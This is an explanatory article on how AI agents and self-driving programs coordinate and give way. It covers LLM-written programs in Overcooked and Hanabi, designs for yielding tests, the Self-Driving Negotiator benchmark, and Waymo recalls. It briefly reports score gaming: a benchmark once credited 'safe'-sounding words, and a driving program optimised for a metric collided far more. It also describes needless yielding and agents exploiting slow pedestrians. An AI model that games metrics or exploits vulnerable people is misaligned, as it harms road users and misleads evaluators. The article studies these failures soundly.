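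The effect of shared training data is harder to assess. All these models were trained on much of the same text, so they may favour the same solutions. Chirra and colleagues tested what four models knew about Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of its six standard kitchens, though two Claude models named them all, and no model could redraw one exactly. In two kitchens the researchers designed, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 with separately written partners, compared with 31 and 36 for self-play. The models therefore seem unlikely to have memorised the answers. But two models with no knowledge of a kitchen could still approach it in similar ways that make their programs compatible.

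In the card game Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1's programs played with a bot that hobbyists, not a language model, had built to follow conventions popular with human players. Without instructions about these conventions, the programs averaged 14.9 out of 25, while agents trained by off-belief learning averaged 5.2 with the same bot. With a written description of the conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The models could recall most of the conventions when asked, so some of their success with strangers probably comes from having read about the same human customs. This can't explain the whole improvement over older models, because those models had presumably read much of the same text and still chose opposite rules.

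The two studies also used different games. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in both, chose an arbitrary signal about nine times in ten in Cat & Dog, yet its programs for Overcooked V2 did well with strangers. Cat & Dog ends after one signal and one reply, while cooks in Overcooked V2 have hundreds of moves to notice a misunderstanding and try something else. Two cars at a narrow gap have more time than Alice and Bob but much less than two cooks. Chirra and colleagues report no results for Narrow Tunnel or Cat & Dog, so their work doesn't show whether the newest models would still choose opposite rules in those games.

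### When each wants to go first

The players in both studies share a score, so no player gains individually by going first. In chicken, an agent does better if the other gives way, so it may refuse a rule that it understands. The dining philosophers are closer to chicken because each has its own hunger to satisfy, but the same philosophers meet again every turn.

More capable models could make such contests worse, depending on the goal they are given. When Chirra and colleagues asked models to maximise only their scores in self-play, the more capable models did better with their own partners and lost more when they met strangers. A company that asked a strong model to minimise delays within its own fleet might get a program that works badly with everyone else's cars.

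None of the three studies tests a single game of chicken between current models. Zhou and colleagues' negotiations over road space come closer, but both agents ran on a small model. When both were aggressive, they usually failed to agree.

The chicken table gives a sense of how reliable two machines would have to be. Suppose they fail to coordinate in a share *f* of their meetings, and that half of these failures are crashes and half are stalls. Each car's average loss is then

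2.5(1 − *f*) + 505*f* = 2.5 + 502.5*f* seconds.

At the 17% failure rate between different models' programs in Narrow Tunnel, the average loss is 88 seconds, far more than the 10 seconds each car would lose if both always yielded. Trying to coordinate would be better than always yielding only if the cars failed in fewer than 1.5% of meetings. If they can brake in time and lose only 20 seconds each when both claim the right of way, the average loss at the same failure rate is 4.6 seconds, and trying to coordinate is worthwhile unless they fail in more than 60% of meetings. But this assumes that the standoff ends after 20 seconds, whereas the pairs that failed in Narrow Tunnel were typically still stuck when the game ended.

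## How to test whether an agent gives way well

If a test counted only collisions, a parked car would get a perfect score. A good test of giving way records five things about the same set of meetings:

- how many end in a collision
- how many end in a deadlock
- how much time each side loses
- how often the agent yields when it doesn't need to
- whether some groups of people have to wait more often than others

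The fourth is the hardest to measure on a real street, because nobody sees what would have happened if the agent had gone first. In a simulator, testers can rerun the meeting with the agent going first and check whether the other party would have had to brake or change course. The fifth matters because an agent can do well on average by taking advantage of whoever is slowest to move.

The invented figures below are for 1,000 meetings between an agent and a pedestrian at a narrow passage.

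| Measure (invented figures) | Agent that always yields | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 2 |
| Deadlocks | 150 | 10 |
| Average time the agent loses | 7 seconds | 1 second |
| Average time the pedestrian loses | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Meetings in which the agent yields needlessly | 400 | 5 |
| Slow walkers who have to wait | 15% | 95% |
| Other walkers who have to wait | 15% | 60% |

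The first agent has the better safety record, but the second, bolder agent wastes less time. Combining safety and time into one score doesn't settle which is better, because the result depends on how many seconds of delay a collision counts as. The bolder agent saves 4 seconds per meeting in total and causes one collision in every 500 meetings, so it scores higher if a collision counts as less than 2,000 seconds, and far lower if it counts as 100,000.

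Combined scores hide the same difference between real driving programs. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of driving tests around roadworks, gave two programs combined scores of 0.65 and 0.63. One made more progress by driving more aggressively, and the other broke fewer rules.

Testers also have to decide which collisions to blame on the agent. A common rule excuses a car that was standing still. That is fair if the car was waiting at a red light, but the rule also excuses a car that stops in the middle of a junction. Some failures are easier to measure by asking people than by computing them. After each game in their kitchen study, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed that the agent "frequently got in my way".

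### Choosing the stranger

The simplest test partner is a recording of a real person. But recorded drivers can't react, so if the agent enters a gap later than the original car did, the test may count a collision that a real driver would have avoided by waiting.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether other vehicles react to the one being tested. They rebuilt recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes, so a driving program could leave the original path and still receive realistic camera images. Four programs then drove 656 episodes twice, once among recorded vehicles and once among simulated ones that followed the same routes but braked when something blocked them.

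Collisions that were not the test car's fault occurred in 195 episodes with recorded traffic, but in only 9 with reactive traffic. In nearly all of the 195, a vehicle ran into the test car from behind, and few of these collisions followed hard braking. A recorded test can therefore penalise a car for slowing down to let somebody through. Collisions that were the test car's fault rose from 113 to 139 with reactive traffic, a difference that could be due to chance. The four programs ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, so recordings may be good enough for a rough comparison.

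However, they are a poor target for training. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares driving programs before and after developers optimised them for a standard score. One of them, Qwen-Drive, improved slightly in an open-loop test, but in a closed-loop test, where other traffic could react, its collisions rose from 13 to 57.

Simulated people can react, but only in ways their designers built in. *nuPlan-R* (2025) points out that simulated drivers who follow a standard formula for keeping their distance often behave uncooperatively at junctions, and replaces them with drivers that learned from data. Li and colleagues' simulated pedestrians are more responsive. Their chance of stepping out depends on the gap in traffic, how long they have waited and whether the car is yielding. The researchers fitted most of this behaviour to recorded crossings, but the recordings contained so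 few yielding cars that they had to assume how strongly people respond to one. The results of any test of yielding that used these pedestrians would therefore depend partly on that assumption.

Tests of software agents have a similar problem when language models play the people the agents serve. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an earlier study of customer service tasks in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones. In a priority conflict, an overly polite partner would make a bold agent look better than it is.

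Developers can instead use agents built by somebody else. Researchers usually run one training program several times with different random starting points and treat the resulting agents as strangers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this shortcut on agents trained with other-play in the card game Yokai. They varied the training code in 22 ways and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, so the shortcut made no meaningful difference. But one team wrote all the versions, using the same training method. Agents from two car companies that haven't agreed on a method could differ much more.

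Partners held out from training can also be unrepresentative because their mix of behaviors differs from that of the strangers the agent will meet. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow gap and can brake in time, so each loses 20 seconds if both claim the gap. The best choice then depends on what share of strangers claim it.

| Strangers who claim | Agent's average loss if it claims | Agent's average loss if it yields |
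|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in a developer's test pool | 4 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 60%, as on an aggressive street | 12 seconds | 7 seconds |

A developer who tested agents with the first pool would ship the wrong one for the second street, even if every partner in the pool behaved like a real driver. Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting a separate score for each kind of partner, as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) does for copies of the agent, partners from other training runs, partners trained by other methods, imitations of people and real people.

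It isn't clear how well the easier tests predict the last one. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* notes that researchers rarely check this, and describes a planned study in which 100 people will play with four kinds of agent to see whether the ranking holds. The check matters because, in Yang and colleagues' two-stage test, advice that seemed useless against recordings more than doubled the score with live partners.

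Live tests needn't be expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid each of their 73 participants 11 dollars to play six games, or about 800 dollars for 438 games. That is enough games to measure how often an agent gets stuck, but far too few to measure rare collisions. The games also took place in an on-screen kitchen, where nobody could be hurt.

### The Self-Driving Negotiator

One recent benchmark tests giving way directly. Kumar (2026), in *Self-Driving Negotiator*, has a language model drive a car from written descriptions of positions, speeds and recent movements. Every half second of simulated time, the model chooses whether to proceed, yield or stop. At the start of each episode, the program secretly decides what the other party intends, so the same opening scene can call for opposite actions. There are three situations:

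- **Standoff:** another car approaches a T-junction and will either drive through or brake to let the model's car go.
- **Pedestrian:** someone steps towards the road and either crosses or stops short.
- **Merge:** a car in the next lane either makes room or doesn't.

The model succeeds if it gets through without a collision before time runs out. An early version of the test also gave credit for explanations that contained words like "safe" and "yield", but Kumar removed that credit because a model could earn it without driving well.

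Six models each played 200 episodes of every situation. The table also includes two programs that ignore the other party.

| Driver | Standoff | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83% | 71% | 50% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 49% | 56% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 44% | 50% | 62% |
| *Always proceeds* | 49% | 61% | 64% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 17% | 52% | 56% |
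| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58% | 58% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 62% | 39% | 47% |
| *Always stops* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the six models did worse on average than a program that always drives on. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 56%, but that figure doesn't show how much its results differed between scenarios. It was almost perfect in the standoff but ran out of time in 65% of the pedestrian episodes. In one, it braked for a pedestrian who had only feinted, then nudged forward without ever clearing the crossing. Mistral Small 3.2 chose the right manoeuvre in the standoff 92% of the time but completed it only 58% of the time.

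The program that always stops never succeeded, and it still collided in 52% of standoffs, perhaps because it stopped in the other car's path. Under the rule that excuses stationary cars, it might not have been blamed for any of these collisions.

Kumar also tested harder versions of the standoff. Adding random noise to the other car's movements had little effect, because the models could average it out over several turns. When the other car instead bluffed by first acting as if it had the opposite intention, Qwen3-30B's success rate fell from 90% to 40% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 90% to 60%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed near 100%. Gemini apparently waited until the other car had committed.

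A short set of handwritten rules, such as creeping forward and watching the response, succeeded every time in the main comparison, although another of Kumar's tables lists a success rate of 89% for the standoff. The task is therefore solvable. However, the models tested are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what makes priority conflicts hard. The model doesn't have to see anything, because the text gives it every position and speed. The other party's decision is scripted in advance, so the test can't show what happens when two agents each wait for the other to decide. Because the right answer to a determined driver is always to yield, an agent that gave way to every bully would score very well, even though people might learn to exploit it on a real street.

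### Finding the conventions behind a score

A low cross-play score, like that of the language models' programs in Narrow Tunnel, shows that the agents had incompatible habits but not which ones. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) use a more direct measure, which they call the convention gap. It comes from Hanabi, a card game played with hints.

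Each time someone plays a card, a program works out the exact chance that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Over many plays,

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

A large gap suggests that players read more into each other's actions than the hints literally state. For example, people sometimes play a card they have no hint about right after their partner gives a colour hint about a different card. Based on the hints alone, this move should fail 69.6% of the time, but it failed only 5.7% of the time, a gap of about 64 percentage points. Experienced players call this move the finesse and teach it to each other.

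Fukushima and Puphal compared 425 human games with games played by agents trained by off-belief learning. Agents at higher levels infer more from hints.

| Players | Convention gap over all plays |
|---|---|
| Agents, first level | 1.6 points |
| Agents, fifth level | 21.7 points |
| People | 26.2 points |

The method then traces the gap to particular habits. Playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it accounted for three quarters of the fifth-level agents' gap. People had the same habit, and their gap for it was about as large. The agents differed from people mainly in that they hardly ever made moves like the finesse. So an agent could work well with people in common situations and still misread them in a rare one, which would barely change its average score.

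A bigger gap doesn't mean better play. The fifth-level agents averaged 24.16 points out of 25 and the people 18.52. The size of the gap also doesn't show how much an agent depends on a convention. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped agents from acting at once on colour hints, the agents lost about 2 points per game, but they often played the same card a turn later. Blocking the eight habits that contributed most, one at a time, lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points. Blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84, because the agents could no longer replace one habit with another. Similarly, a tester who removed only one cue from a street scene could wrongly conclude that a car hardly uses it.

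In the study, programs trained to imitate the human players kept the conventions that people share with the agents but lost those specific to people. An agent that coordinates well with such a program may therefore not have been tested on the conventions that matter most.

All this evidence comes from one card game and a community that teaches its conventions. A positive gap can also have a simpler cause, such as a partner who tends to give hints about playable cards. A deck of cards allows an exact prediction, which a street doesn't, but traffic researchers could try a rough version of the test. They could estimate from speeds and distances how often two drivers would be expected to clash, then check which cues are present when drivers clash less often than that.

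### How many encounters are enough

Collisions are so rare that a clean record proves little until it is very long. If each encounter has a probability *p* of ending in a collision, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, hence *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Showing that an agent collides in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters without a collision. If one collision occurs, the test needs about 47,000 encounters. No collisions in 438 encounters, the number of games in Zhang and colleagues' study, would rule out only collision rates above about one in 146. If deadlocks are common, measuring them takes fewer encounters. For example, if 17% of 400 encounters end in a deadlock, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

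A large fleet can collect 30,000 encounters quickly, but they have to resemble the ones that matter. If a police officer directs traffic in only one of every 1,000 encounters, the fleet needs 30 million encounters to establish the same bound for those encounters. At least part of the count also has to start again whenever the software changes.

### What deployment reveals

Waymo's recall in November 2026 involved such a rare situation. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars, which could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer at a junction before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).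 Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

An officer's signal settles who goes first, so this wasn't a priority conflict. But it exposed a weakness that would matter in one, because a car has to remember a cue after it can no longer see it. A test that kept the officer in view throughout would have missed the fault. Testers can now hide a simulated officer behind a passing van for two seconds or ten. Hogan suggests a harder case, in which the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer.

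An earlier Waymo recall is more relevant to giving way. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, some cars stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on before the lights went off. While a car was yielding, its software calculated that the car might be blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. Yielding and not obstructing are both reasonable aims, but here they conflicted, as they do in the state laws on delivery robots.

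The rule about not obstructing buses already existed, but the fault appeared only after an update in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Waymo found the first case by monitoring its fleet, and later counted 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Its fix may not have been enough. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into further cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses, most of which happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

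Recalls are more likely to reveal too little caution than too much, though. A car that goes when it should wait may hit someone or get a ticket, but one that waits needlessly for 20 seconds usually leaves no trace outside the company's logs, unless somebody films it. To measure excessive caution, regulators would have to ask companies for figures on deadlocks and delays.

### What official standards require

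In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted common rules for automated driving, which require audited safety management and a shared way of validating vehicles (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, identifies them as Regulation 185. The draft required vehicles not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. A revision to the guidance, proposed in May, clarified that they could still interact normally with other traffic, such as by using a slip road or slowing down for traffic lights (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

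Britain is taking a similar approach. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation, sets out draft principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use public roads. The vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists "interaction with other road users" as one of five areas of behaviour the principles cover.

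Both standards could apply to a robotaxi that blocks a narrow street, but "unreasonable" and "careful and competent" don't specify how many seconds of waiting are too many, or which of two careful and competent drivers should go first. To turn these standards into a pass mark, a regulator would have to choose the partners, set a limit for each of the five measures, and decide how many deadlocks are acceptable to prevent one collision.
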